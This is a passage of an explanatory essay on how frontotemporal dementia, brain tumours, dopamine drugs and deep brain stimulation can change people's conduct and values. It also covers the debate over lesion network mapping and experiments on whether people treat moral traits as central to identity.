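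Unlike Gage, people with frontotemporal dementia have not been in a coma or disfigured, and clinics can study dozens of them with roughly similar damage. People with Alzheimer's are a useful comparison group because they too are ill, ageing and living with worried relatives, but their frontal lobes are usually less affected at first. If illness and strain alone made people callous, people with Alzheimer's should become callous about as often as those with frontotemporal dementia.

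A slow change also gives patients time to notice it and object, much as the Brazilian civil servant took precautions against his own temper. Whether they object is some evidence of whether they still hold their old values.

### Changes in politics, religion and dress

Some patients change their convictions as well as their manners. In *Neuroanatomy of the self* (2001), Bruce Miller and his colleagues looked for changes of "self" in 72 people with frontotemporal dementia, counting dramatic changes in political, social or religious values, or in style of dress. Seven patients had changed, and in six of them the damage was worst in the right frontal lobe. A Newswise press release about the study, *minds key to self image discovered*, describes a tight-fisted, short-tempered man, puritanical about sex, who became relaxed and sexually tolerant and urged his children to share his new philosophy.

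Seven patients are too few to support the suggestion, reported in Scientific American's *Study Suggests Where Sense of Self Resides*, that researchers might have found the part of the brain that controls our sense of self. The category of "self" also covers different kinds of change. A man who starts wearing loud shirts may have come to love colour, or he may have stopped caring what the neighbours think. Greater sexual tolerance could likewise come from a loss of disgust. The father's wish to convert his children is harder to explain as a loss, because merely ceasing to disapprove would give him no reason to try to persuade them.

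New convictions can also appear when the damage is mainly on the left. *Neuroanatomical and cellular degeneration associated with a social disorder* describes two patients who developed rigid new belief systems. One, whose brain had shrunk most in the left temporal lobe, built a set of values around positivity and the physical features and behaviour of pigs. The other, with damage mainly to the right frontal and temporal lobes, compulsively pursued themes of positivity and spirituality.

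Religious change more often seems to take the form of stronger belief. According to *Semantic dementia*, patients with frontotemporal dementia are more likely than those with Alzheimer's to become more intensely religious. The paper suggests that mental rigidity may reinforce their worship. It also suggests that the disease alters how people respond to rewards, since some patients also become obsessed with sweet food or music. A lifelong believer who now prays all day may have the same conviction as before but have lost the interests that used to compete with it.

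The disease doesn't always reduce concern for others. *Neurodegenerative Disease and the Experience of Homelessness* describes people with related diseases that first affect language. One began volunteering at a women's homeless shelter, and another joined a weekly effort to feed homeless people. These cases are weak evidence that the disease can create concern, because both people volunteered through or alongside an active church life and were past 70, when many healthy people take up such work.

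### Knowing that an act is wrong

Mario Mendez and his colleagues, who ran the study in which patients knew the moral norms but struggled with quick, emotional judgements, also studied how patients behaved. *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* (Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues, 2015) reports that Mendez's group found sociopathic behaviour, such as unsolicited sexual acts and traffic violations, in more than half of 28 patients with the behavioural variant, compared with 7 per cent of people with Alzheimer's.

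Liljegren and colleagues describe a 59-year-old woman who trespassed on the same private property every day because she enjoyed it, although she had been warned she would be prosecuted. She also liked to empty bags of rubbish from a moving car and watch each piece bounce on the road. Another patient kept asking strangers for their phone numbers and told the police he felt no remorse.

Liljegren and colleagues attribute such behaviour to lost control, since patients can sometimes say that an act was wrong but lack the brain circuits that would stop them. Lost control explains a sudden grab at someone's purse better than it explains the daily trespassing, because the woman had a full day between visits to reconsider. Either the owner's wishes and the threat of arrest had stopped mattering much to her, or her pleasure in the place had come to outweigh them.

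The case of an 83-year-old woman with Alzheimer's contrasts with frontotemporal dementia. When she returned a pie to a grocery shop, the staff told her she could exchange it another day. A few weeks later she took a pie without paying, and told the police she had forgotten. On another occasion she filled a trolley for a food bank, found that the shop had no collection point, and wheeled the unpaid food out to take it to a donation centre across the street. She still wanted to help hungry people but had lost track of what she owed the shop.

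Brain scans do not clearly separate lost concern from lost control. *The Role of the Right Hemisphere in Emotional and Behavioral Disorders* describes a study that linked apathy and disinhibition to overlapping areas, including the orbitofrontal cortex and part of the right temporal lobe. It also describes 26 patients with the behavioural variant who had trouble recognising emotion and sarcasm in filmed scenes. Like the injured patients who misread emotions, they may miss the anger in a homeowner's voice, regardless of what they care about.

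### How often patients break the law

Liljegren and colleagues searched the notes of 2,397 patients seen at a San Francisco memory clinic between 1999 and 2012 for words such as "arrest", "shoplifting" and "violence". They counted crimes as well as breaches of decorum that might have led to legal trouble. *Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) later combined 14 studies covering 236,360 people. The table gives the percentage of patients who had behaved in these ways. Semantic variant primary progressive aphasia, the second diagnosis listed, is a related disease that erodes knowledge of what words and objects mean.

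| Diagnosis | San Francisco clinic | Mean across studies |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia | 37.4% | 52.8% |
| Semantic variant primary progressive aphasia | 27.0% | 34.7% |
| Huntington's disease | 20.0% | 15.5% |
| Vascular or mixed dementia | not reported | 17.3% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 7.7% | 12.3% |
| Parkinsonian syndromes | not reported | 6.4% |

The ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages. Schroeter and colleagues had data on 223,169 people with Alzheimer's but only 339 with the behavioural variant, and the studies defined offending differently. In comparisons within studies that used the same method for both groups, the odds of offending were about eight times higher in the behavioural variant than in Alzheimer's.

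Most of the offences were minor. Among the 171 San Francisco patients with the behavioural variant, 25 had stolen something, 14 had made sexual advances and seven had urinated in public. Of these patients, 6.4 per cent had been violent, and about half of the violence was verbal. Among people with Alzheimer's, most offences were traffic offences. The German review *Criminal behavior in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimerʼs disease* attributes their offences largely to being overwhelmed, for example when they forget to pay a bill or cause an accident in confusing traffic.

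Memory clinics probably see an unrepresentative group of patients, because a family is more likely to seek a specialist for a man who has been arrested than for one who sits quietly in front of the television. Socially inappropriate behaviour also counts towards a diagnosis of the behavioural variant, so people who offend are more likely to receive it. Clinic notes can miss offences, though, if nobody told the doctor about them or the doctor didn't write them down.

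Examining the brain after death makes misdiagnosis less likely, but it doesn't correct for which patients reach a clinic. Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, studied Swedish patients whose diagnoses were confirmed this way. *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates* reports their figures for criminal behaviour as 42 per cent in frontotemporal dementia and 14.9 per cent in Alzheimer's. The evidence on violence is less consistent. In a thesis that draws on both the Swedish and the San Francisco patients, Liljegren concludes that physical aggression is more frequent in Alzheimer's than in frontotemporal dementia, whereas the San Francisco records showed more violence in the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia.

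The case of one San Francisco patient suggests that the location of the damage matters more than the disease that causes it. He had the symptoms of behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, and he stole, made sexual advances and was violent, but the disease in his brain turned out to be Alzheimer's.

Police registers avoid the bias of specialist clinics, although they miss offences that nobody reports. Schroeter and colleagues describe Finnish research that matched medical and police records for about 90,000 people. In the four years before diagnosis, people with frontotemporal dementia and people with Alzheimer's both offended more than the general population. After diagnosis, offending fell by up to half. Women with frontotemporal dementia then offended about as often as women in the general population, and the other patient groups offended less. The fall probably happened because patients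 were older and more disabled, and because their families now knew to watch them and take away the car keys, rather than because patients had recovered their old concerns.

### Patients who describe their former selves

Anosognosia is the neurological term for a patient's lack of awareness of their own impairment. A person with Alzheimer's may not realise how much they forget, while patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia are often unaware that their character has changed.

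Rankin and colleagues measured personality change in 12 patients with frontotemporal dementia, 10 with early Alzheimer's and 11 healthy older people. Each participant filled in a questionnaire about their present personality. A close relative filled in the same questionnaire twice, once describing the person now and once describing them before the illness, or some years earlier if they were healthy. The questionnaire gave scores on eight traits, including warmth, coldness, dominance and aloofness. The average score on each trait is 50, and about two-thirds of people score between 40 and 60.

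The clearest result was for aloofness. According to their relatives, the patients with frontotemporal dementia had become about 22 points more aloof since falling ill. The patients' ratings of their own aloofness were about 21 points below their relatives' current ratings, but only about one point from their relatives' ratings of how they used to be. On six of the eight traits, the patients' self-ratings were closer to their old personality than to their current one, and on the other two they were about equally close to each. Random or careless answers would not have matched the past so well. Rankin and colleagues concluded that the patients had stopped updating their picture of themselves when they fell ill.

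Patients' self-ratings did not match their past personalities exactly. On dominance, one of the six traits, their self-ratings were only slightly closer to relatives' ratings of their past personality (about seven points away) than to ratings of their present one (about nine). Patients also rated themselves about five points warmer, and five points less cold, than relatives said they had been even before the illness. Healthy participants tended to rate themselves slightly less favorably than their relatives did, so some of the patients' error may be flattery rather than an old self-image. How much is unclear, because the study had only 12 patients and relatives' memories were its only record of the past.

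People with Alzheimer's also gave outdated descriptions of some traits. They overestimated how outgoing they still were and underestimated how submissive they had become. But they judged their own coldness accurately, and they knew they had become less assertive.

Rankin and colleagues did not ask patients whether they had changed. *Cognition and behaviour in frontotemporal dementia with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* does compare 15 behavioural-variant patients' own reports of behavioural change with reports from people who knew them well. The median score for increased apathy was 1 from patients and 38 from informants. For disinhibition, the medians were 0 and 19. These gaps indicate that such patients are not simply using old-fashioned words for a change they recognise.

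Patients with the behavioural variant also tend to overrate their concern for others. In *Neural substrates of socioemotional self-awareness in neurodegenerative disease*, Sollberger, Rosen and colleagues (2014) asked patients and relatives to rate the patient's empathic concern, meaning sympathy for people in difficulty. Relatives gave 28 patients with the behavioural variant an average score of 21, compared with about 29 for healthy participants. The patients rated themselves almost six points higher than their relatives did, near the healthy range. Across everyone in the study, people who overrated their own concern tended to have damage towards the front of the right temporal lobe.

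Sollberger and colleagues note that this region is involved in self-knowledge and in understanding other people's feelings. A patient might therefore overrate his sympathy because he has an outdated picture of himself, no longer grasps what sympathy involves, or fails to notice how other people react to him. The questionnaires can't distinguish these explanations.

Patients may have a less detailed picture of themselves as well as an outdated one. El Haj, Kapogiannis and Boutoleau-Bretonnière (2022), in *Who am I?*, asked people to complete sentences beginning "I am". Patients with the behavioural variant produced fewer sentences than healthy people did about their bodies, their social lives and their minds. Apathy could explain much of this, since an apathetic person may give short answers to any open question. Not all patients are oblivious. *Living with a diagnosis of behavioural-variant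 frontotemporal dementia*, based on interviews with five people, found bewilderment and a sense of threat to the self, alongside the question "What's the problem?"

### New values or missing ones?

Rankin's patients still described themselves as warm after losing much of their warmth, which looks more like losing a value than gaining a new one. If the disease had given a kind man a new value, such as putting himself first, we would expect him to defend it, or at least to recognise himself in it. But these patients did not describe themselves as cold people who saw nothing wrong with being cold.

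The father who lectured his children about sex is different because he endorsed his new outlook and tried to spread it. The patient whose values centred on pigs is apparently different too. If such convictions last and guide what a person chooses and feels, they are values, however strange their origin. But this is hard to judge because repetitive and ritualistic behaviour is one of the six diagnostic features, and a person can feel driven to repeat a ritual without caring about what it stands for.

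Other traits that seem new may have been there before. Patrick began to wear decorated hats and clothes that he had altered himself, and Ana says that what followed his diagnosis "was not only loss". She also realised that his artistic side had begun to show earlier, without her noticing. A man who has always liked bright clothes might dress soberly for decades because he cares about looking professional. If he stopped caring about that, he might start to wear bright clothes and seem transformed, even though his values had changed only by the loss of that one.

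Loss is therefore the better general description, though a few patients seem to gain convictions they never had. To count these patients properly, researchers would need to know what people cared about before they fell ill, without relying on a relative's memory. The disease is sometimes inherited, and 23 of the 104 patients in Rascovsky's sample who had genetic screening carried a mutation that causes it. Researchers could ask healthy carriers in such families about their politics, faith and loyalties, and ask again when symptoms begin.

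## Can a tumour, drug or electrode create a new desire, and does removing it restore the old one?

Frontotemporal dementia only gets worse, so nobody can find out what a patient would care about if the damage went away. Some other causes of changed conduct are reversible. A surgeon can remove a tumour, a doctor can stop a drug, and an electrode stops working when its battery runs out. If the old conduct then returns, its return is better evidence of the cause than any single scan. It also suggests that the old values had survived in some form.

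### A tumour that grew back

In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow reported on a 40-year-old schoolteacher who had been strongly interested in pornography since adolescence but denied any earlier attraction to children. During 2000 he began collecting pornography, including images of children, and paying for sex. He made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter, who told her mother. A court convicted him and let him choose between a treatment programme and prison. Although he badly wanted to avoid prison, he propositioned staff and other patients, and the programme expelled him.

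The evening before his sentencing, he went to hospital with a headache. He had thoughts of suicide and was afraid he would rape his landlady. Doctors found that he walked unsteadily, could not copy simple drawings, and did not seem to mind that he had wet himself. A scan showed a tumour pressing on his right orbitofrontal cortex. A University of Virginia news item describes the tumour as the size of an egg.

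After surgeons removed the tumour, the sexual behaviour stopped and he could walk and draw properly again. He completed a programme for sexual addiction, and seven months later he moved back in with his family. In October 2001 the headache returned and he secretly began collecting pornography again. The tumour had regrown, and the behaviour stopped again after surgeons operated a second time.

Two onsets and two recoveries that match the growth and removal of the tumour are much harder to attribute to coincidence or fright than a single recovery after an operation would be. Fear of prison is also a poor explanation, because he had faced prison before the first operation and still failed the programme. The headache and the pornography came before the scan that showed the tumour was back, so knowing about the tumour did not lead his doctors to look for a relapse.

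Some specialists doubted that tumours cause paedophilia. Patrick Kelly, a New York neurosurgeon, told CBS News that he had never seen it happen. He had seen tumours make people hyperactive, forgetful or apathetic, but usually only when the tumour was as big as an orange. His experience is good evidence that such cases are rare, but it does little to outweigh the sequence of events in this one.

### A new attraction or a weaker restraint?

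The tumour might have given the schoolteacher a new attraction, or it might have weakened the restraint that had kept him from acting on an existing one, and perhaps from noticing it. The behaviour would stop after surgery in either case, so we can't tell from the reversal which happened. According to CBS News, Burns acknowledged that the tumour may have released existing urges.

Several details suggest weakened restraint rather than a new desire. He propositioned adults as well as a child, when doing so could send him to prison. He also feared what he might do to his landlady, which suggests he had not adopted it as an aim. For the period after the tumour regrew, the report mentions only secret pornography, which had interested him since his teens.

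But he also hid his conduct for weeks, which takes planning. Burns and Swerdlow report that he knew his behaviour was unacceptable but that his desire for pleasure overrode that knowledge. Like the woman who trespassed on the same property every day, he had time to reconsider, so he may have stopped caring as much as he used to. It is hard to judge how much the harm to his stepdaughter troubled him, since he had reason to show remorse whether or not he felt it.

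The second tumour case looks more like a plain failure of judgement. Atlas of Science's *Pedophilia emerging in a 64 years old pediatrician* describes a doctor who had shown no pedophilic urges before. He offended in a kindergarten's medical office with the door wide open, taking none of the schoolteacher's precautions.

Most reviewers have concluded that brain disease rarely, if ever, creates sexual attraction to children by itself. Sebastian Mohnke and his colleagues reviewed the published cases in 2014 and found that the offending usually came with a general increase in sexual behaviour, poor impulse control or a wider change of personality. *Pedophilia and Temporal Lobe Disturbances* describes two professional men who offended late in life, one with frontotemporal dementia and one with scarring in both hippocampi. Both had recently become more sexually active in general, and the paper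 suggests that this unmasked a predisposition.

The suggestion is plausible but hard to test. If a man never noticed a predisposition or acted on it before he fell ill, the main evidence for it is what he did afterwards. Almost any new desire could be explained as a hidden old one.

Cristina Scarpazza and her colleagues argue that paedophilia caused by brain disease is a separate disorder from paedophilia with no known cause. In *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* they collected the reported cases, including the schoolteacher's, and mapped each patient's brain damage. The locations varied widely, but 95 per cent of them belonged to a single network of connected regions, though the significance of that result depends on the method used to obtain it.

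### How lesion network mapping works

A lesion is a patch of damaged tissue. Lesions in different places can cause the same symptom, roughly as faults in different streets can cut power to the same house if they all lie on its supply line. In *Lesion network mapping for symptom localization*, Joutsa, Corp and Fox (2022) describe lesion network mapping as a way to link symptoms to circuits rather than to single regions.

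Researchers first draw each patient's lesion on a standard map of the brain. They then use scans of about 1,000 healthy people at rest, rather than measuring the patient's own connections, to see how closely activity at the injured spot rises and falls with activity everywhere else in the brain. This gives one map of connections per patient. Finally, they overlay the maps and look for regions connected to most of the lesions, often at least three-quarters of them.

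Darby, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, applied this method to the 17 patients whose reports clearly showed that the lesion came before the antisocial behaviour. The lesions were scattered, but all were connected to the same network. Lesions that caused four other syndromes had a different pattern of connections. The result was similar in another 23 patients for whom the order was less certain.

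According to Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers intrigued by possible link between brain lesions, criminal behavior* (2017), the network is involved in moral decisions in healthy people, but not in cognitive control or empathy. If that is right, it is evidence that these patients had begun to weigh right and wrong differently, rather than becoming less able to restrain themselves. The evidence is indirect, though, because most brain regions have several functions, and a region that is active when healthy people consider moral questions need not store their values.

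The finding also can't be used to predict crime. Michael Fox, who worked on the study, said its predictive value was unknown, and his team stressed that many people with lesions in the network never offend. *The origins of evil* reanalysed the same 17 lesions using maps of which regions tend to be active together during tasks. The maps from different lesions overlapped by 29.4 per cent at most, which suggests the patients had less in common than a single "crime network" implies.

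### Would random injuries give the same map?

In December 2024 Martijn van den Heuvel, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, was trying the technique on psychosis when he noticed that his network looked like those published for addiction and depression. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* reports that he kept finding the same map in other papers, including ones on migraine and vertigo. He and his colleagues traced the resemblance to the technique's arithmetic.

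All the healthy scans can be boiled down to one square table, C. Each row of C belongs to one brain region and lists how strongly it is connected to every other region. The method amounts to picking out the rows for the injured regions and adding them up:

network map = (m₁ × C) + (m₂ × C) + … + (mₛ × C)

m₁ marks which regions are injured in the first patient, m₂ does the same for the second, and so on. C is the same for every symptom.

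Suppose a toy brain has a hub, H, connected to three other regions, X, Y and Z, with strengths of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. The X–Y connection is 0.1, X–Z is 0.2 and Y–Z is 0.1. If one patient has an injury in X and another in Y, we can add up each remaining region's connections to the injured regions. The total is 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.1, for H and 0.3 for Z. If the injuries are in Y and Z instead, H gets 1.1 and X gets 0.3. With X and Z, H gets 1.2 and Y gets 0.2. H has the highest total in all three cases, so a map of these totals gives no information about what was wrong with the patients.

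Real brains have many more regions, but the same thing happens when lesions are widely scattered. *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) found that with 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number for such studies, the map already resembles a plain list of how well connected each region is. Of the 102 published networks it reanalysed, 78 showed a significant trace of this pattern. Randomly shuffling the lesions around the brain often gave much the same map.

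Defenders reply that careful studies never relied on the raw map. Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, describes a reanalysis by Shan Siddiqi and Fox, who say they compare each map with maps from lesions that caused other symptoms, and that what remains is specific to the condition. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, for example, checked its result against 716 lesions linked to 22 other syndromes. Darby and colleagues made a similar comparison, but with only four syndromes.

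Van den Heuvel and his colleagues don't accept this answer. They argue that a mixed collection of other lesions itself produces the map of well-connected regions, so the comparison largely repeats the earlier test. When they compared 78 maps with maps from random artificial lesions, 70 did not stand out even by a lenient standard.

A later preprint, *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, finds that some maps do differ from chance. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) moved each lesion to random places 10,000 times, keeping its size and shape, and tested whether the real map beat the random ones. The maps for visual loss, amnesia and stuttering passed and highlighted plausible regions, such as the visual cortex for visual loss. The maps for migraine and for a mixture of unrelated lesions failed. The method can therefore find real networks, but a published map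 should pass this test before anyone trusts it.

Cui and colleagues did not include crime, religion or politics among the ten conditions they studied. The network that Darby and colleagues found is still a hypothesis. The same caution applies to Scarpazza's 95 per cent, because scattered lesions tend to share a network regardless of what they have in common. This doesn't affect the schoolteacher's case, which rests on the order of events rather than on a network map.

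Related work looks at white matter, the fibres that carry signals between brain regions. Dolan (2025), in *Brain injuries linked to criminal behavior*, reports that Isaiah Kletenik and his colleagues found more damage to the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle connecting the orbitofrontal cortex with the front of the temporal lobe, in people who turned to crime after a lesion, especially violent crime. *Forensic neuropathology* (2026) gives the number of patients as 17 and lists several other bundles that were also cut. The number suggests that these are the same 17 people Darby studied. If so, the result is a reanalysis of the old evidence, not an independent confirmation.

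### Religious and political convictions

In 2024 Michael Ferguson and his colleagues used the same technique to look for brain networks linked to religious fundamentalism. They studied 190 people with brain lesions, some of them Vietnam veterans and the rest patients from Iowa, who had filled in a questionnaire on how strongly they believed that one set of teachings contains the basic truth about God and humanity. People whose lesions were connected to a network mainly on the right side of the brain, including the orbitofrontal cortex, tended to score higher.

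Ferguson's group noticed that these lesions resembled the ones linked to crime. That resemblance may not be meaningful, because if van den Heuvel is right, maps of unrelated traits will often look alike for reasons that have nothing to do with the traits.

A 2025 study by Siddiqi, Jordan Grafman and others, also of veterans with head wounds, linked some lesions to more intense political involvement and others to less, but the lesions' location did not predict whether a man was liberal or conservative. This fits the idea that brain damage changes how much people care more readily than what they care about. But van den Heuvel and colleagues show that the map for political involvement, like others, follows the brain's general pattern of connections.

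Both studies are also limited because the researchers had no comparable measure of people's beliefs from before the brain damage. Someone with a high score may have become more fundamentalist, or may have stayed the same while other people of the same age became less so. The schoolteacher's case involves only one patient but allows a clear comparison of before and after.

### Parkinson's drugs and gambling

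Drugs allow before-and-after comparisons in far more people. Parkinson's disease kills cells that produce dopamine, which is involved in movement and reward. Patients usually take levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or a dopamine agonist, which mimics it. Some, particularly those on agonists, begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and his colleagues published a survey of 3,090 treated patients in the United States and Canada. Of these, 13.6 per cent had at least one of the four problems. The rate was 17.1 per cent among patients taking an agonist and 6.9 per cent among those who were not.

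The disease itself might make people compulsive, so Weintraub and others also studied patients who had not yet started treatment. On a broader screening questionnaire, 18.5 per cent of them reported some compulsive behaviour, compared with 20.3 per cent of healthy people. The drugs therefore seem to be responsible. People who take agonists for restless legs, without having Parkinson's, can also develop these compulsions.

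The risk builds up over time. Jean-Christophe Corvol and his colleagues followed 411 French patients for several years and reported in 2018 that about half of those who had ever taken an agonist developed a compulsive behaviour within five years, compared with about one in eight of those who had not. In an earlier series of 11 patients who became pathological gamblers, seven did so within three months of starting the drug or raising the dose.

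A common explanation is that Parkinson's first depletes dopamine in the parts of the brain that control movement, and leaves more of it in the reward circuits. A drug dose that is right for movement may then be too high for the reward circuits, which would make rewards in general more attractive. What the patient pursues depends on the person, and Weintraub's survey found gambling and other compulsions more common in patients with a family history of gambling problems.

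Many patients who develop a sudden passion for slot machines had no interest in gambling before, so "released" fits them less well than it fits the schoolteacher. But the passion may not be a new value, because a value shows in feelings and words as well as in choices. A man who loses his savings at the casino, hides it from his wife and hates himself for it has a strong new craving, but his shame suggests that he still cares about what he cared about before. A patient who enjoys gambling, defends it and resents anyone who wants to change his prescription is closer to having a new value.

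In most patients the craving fades when they stop taking the drug. Eugenia Mamikonyan and her colleagues followed 15 patients with these compulsions for an average of more than two years. Twelve had stopped or sharply reduced their agonist, mostly taking more levodopa instead, and ten of those twelve no longer met the criteria for a compulsive disorder. In Corvol's patients the behaviour also gradually cleared up after they stopped the drug.

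### Electrodes with an off switch

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant thin electrodes in the brain, and a battery in the chest sends pulses through them. The treatment relieves the movement symptoms of Parkinson's, and some doctors use it for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Doctors can turn it off without another operation, so it allows cleaner comparisons than a tumour does.

The clearest example of an acquired taste is a Dutch man with obsessive-compulsive disorder, whom Mariska Mantione and her colleagues described in 2014. He had always listened to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch pop. Some months after brain stimulation began, he heard a Johnny Cash song on the radio, was deeply moved, and soon listened to nothing else. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites, and when it worked again he returned to Cash. Unlike a compulsive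 gambler, he was entirely happy with his new enthusiasm. This is a single case and concerns only music, but it is hard to see what old desire the electrode could have released.

Cases like this have given deep brain stimulation a reputation for changing people's personalities. In 2018 Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen argued that there was too little evidence to support this reputation. They reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found a growing number of ethics papers that discussed changes to personality, identity or the self, but very few studies that had measured such changes in patients. Many of the papers relied on the same few striking cases.

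Gilbert and his colleagues are right about the literature, but their review doesn't show that such changes are rare. If few researchers have measured personality before and after surgery, nobody knows how often it changes. Gilbert had earlier interviewed patients with Parkinson's after the operation, and some told him they no longer felt like themselves.

Even good measurements would be hard to interpret, because doctors usually cut a patient's drugs after the operation. Eugénie Lhommée and her colleagues followed 63 patients whose dopamine medication was cut by 73 per cent on average. Their compulsive behaviours largely disappeared, but apathy became more common. A wife who says her husband lost his drive after surgery may be describing an effect of the lower dose rather than the electrode. He may also be adjusting to life with a body that works again, which can unsettle a marriage even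 if the electrode has no direct effect on his values.

### How much comes back?

Recovery depends largely on whether the cause has destroyed tissue or only interfered with it. The schoolteacher's tumour mostly pushed his orbitofrontal cortex aside, and the cortex seems to have worked normally again once the pressure was gone. E.V.R. was left with damaged tissue, and his behaviour did not improve. J.S. and people with frontotemporal dementia have lost tissue that doctors cannot replace. Some injured patients still improve without regaining the lost tissue, as Gage probably did.

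Drugs leave the brain tissue in place, but stopping them can be slow and unpleasant. In 2010 Christina Rabinak and Melissa Nirenberg described 26 patients who had tapered off a dopamine agonist. Five developed panic, depression, sweating and cravings for the drug, and other Parkinson's medicines did not help. All five had previously had compulsive behaviours, so the patients with most reason to stop may find it hardest. Some go back on the drug, and compulsive behaviours such as gambling can then return.

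The effects of stimulation are the easiest to undo, at least those that depend on the current. Turning it off does not repair any harm from the surgery, such as bleeding in the brain, and the symptoms it was treating return, often at once.

A patient's old desires may return before the rest of his life recovers. A gambler who stops taking his dopamine agonist still has his debts and remembers what winning felt like. The schoolteacher had to convince others that his stepdaughter would be safe before he could go home. Researchers have rarely asked such patients in detail what they cared about before, during and after the change, so "restored" usually means that the unwelcome behaviour stopped.

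In 2004, Albert Leentjens and his colleagues described a Dutch patient with Parkinson's whose brain stimulator had no setting that restored both his movement and his judgement. With it on, he could move well, but he was manic, ran up debts and could not make sound decisions. With it off, his judgement returned, but he was bedridden. His doctors switched it off to ask him which he preferred, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

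## Do people treat moral traits as the core of who someone is?

After Phineas Gage's accident, people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", even though his memory was as good as ever. According to a long tradition in philosophy, people remain who they are by remembering their past. On that view, losing his manners would not have made Gage a different person, and those who thought it had were judging by the wrong thing.

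### The prince and the cobbler

The tradition of tying identity to memory goes back to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. He imagined the soul of a prince moving into the body of a cobbler, carrying the prince's memories. Locke wrote that everyone can see the man in the cobbler's body would be the same person as the prince, and responsible only for what the prince had done. Two centuries later, William James thought that a man who woke up unable to recall his past would feel he was a changed person. The neurologist Oliver Sacks wondered whether disease had "de-souled" a patient with severe amnesia, though he changed his mind after watching the man take the sacrament at Mass.

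Locke's appeal to what everyone sees was a claim about how people think. Strohminger points out in *Identity Is Essentially Moral* that psychologists can test it. Early experiments seemed to support Locke. In 2005 Sergey Blok, George Newman and Lance Rips told participants about a man who receives a brain transplant. Participants were more inclined to say he was no longer himself if he had lost his memories than if only the brain tissue was new. But the experiment didn't compare losing memories with losing other parts of the mind.

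Social psychologists instead proposed distinctiveness, the idea that people are defined by what sets them apart from others, such as their hobbies, quirks and tastes. Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols proposed a third idea, the essential-moral-self hypothesis. It holds that people treat moral traits, those that affect how someone treats others, as the most central part of personal identity. Empathy is a good way to test between these two ideas because it is a moral trait that nearly everyone has. If distinctiveness defined people, losing empathy should matter less to identity than losing an unusual taste in music.

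### Jim's brain transplant

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online experiments with American adults. In one, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who is badly hurt in a car crash in 2049. Doctors replace the damaged parts of his brain with tissue from a frozen stock. Each participant read one of five endings. In the control ending, Jim thinks and acts as he did before. The other four endings each change one thing about him. He can no longer recognise objects, has no memories from before the accident, no longer wants anything, or has lost his moral conscience.

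Participants then rated the statement that the transplant recipient is still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree), with 4 as neutral. The average was 2.3 for the control ending and 2.7 for the Jim who couldn't recognise objects, a difference that could be chance. It was 3.7 for both the Jim without memories and the Jim without desires, and 4.8 for the Jim without a conscience. The severity of his disability alone doesn't explain these ratings, since someone who can't recognise a cup or a door would struggle with almost everything, yet participants still tended to agree that he was Jim.

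However, an average of 4.8 is less than one point past neutral, so participants as a group only leaned towards saying that the man was no longer Jim. The average could also hide a split between people who were sure he was Jim and people who were sure he wasn't. Strohminger and Nichols end their paper by inviting readers to take away a person's moral sensibility and "watch the person disappear", but their participants were more hesitant.

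The reasons people gave support the hypothesis better than the ratings do. Sixty-one per cent of those who read about the lost conscience volunteered that morality is what gives a person his identity. Only 34 per cent of those who read about amnesia said the same of memory, and 23 per cent of those who read about apathy said it of desires. One participant thought amnesia mattered because a man who had forgotten everything he learned while growing up would have a different character.

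In the ending about conscience, Jim can no longer tell right from wrong and is no longer moved by other people's suffering. E.V.R. and many other adult patients lost little of their ability to tell right from wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would judge a Jim who was more like E.V.R., one who still knew that cruelty was wrong but had stopped caring about it.

### A pill for each trait

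In the second experiment, 209 people imagined pills that permanently remove one part of a person's mind and leave everything else unchanged. They rated 62 pills on a scale from 0 per cent (the same person as before) to 100 per cent (someone completely different). Five coders who didn't know the purpose of the study sorted the traits into categories. Pills that removed moral traits scored 60.7 on average, compared with 51.8 for personality traits such as shyness, 40.4 for desires and preferences, 39.2 for memories and 37.7 for perception.

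Single items varied a great deal within these categories:

| What the pill removes | Category | Average judged change |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | Moral traits | 73.6% |
| Traumatic memories | Memory | 65.5% |
| Empathy for the suffering of others | Moral traits | 64.3% |
| Shyness | Personality | 57.3% |
| Politeness | Moral traits | 56.4% |
| Cherished memories of time with parents | Memory | 53.4% |
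| Religious piety | Moral traits | 52.1% |
| Ability to see colour | Perception | 40.6% |
| Enjoyment of rock music | Desires and preferences | 29.3% |
| Memories of commuting to work | Memory | 21.7% |
| Knowing how to ride a bike | Memory | 20.4% |

The low average for memory depends a lot on which memories the researchers chose. Three of the six items were maths, playing the piano and riding a bike, which are knowledge or skills rather than the memories of one's past that Locke had in mind. The two emotionally charged items, traumatic memories and cherished memories of parents, averaged 59.5, almost the same as the moral traits. Of the twelve moral items, only psychopathy and paedophilia scored higher than traumatic memories.

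Strohminger and Nichols think such memories matter because they tie a person to other people. They support this by comparing two deficits of the same kind. Participants thought that losing the ability to recognise loved ones would change someone by 69 per cent, but that losing the ability to recognise celebrities would change them by only 19 per cent, so the relationships must account for the difference. But a woman who can't recognise her husband may be as honest and kind as before, so the comparison is good evidence that people judge identity by relationships and weaker evidence that they judge it by moral traits.

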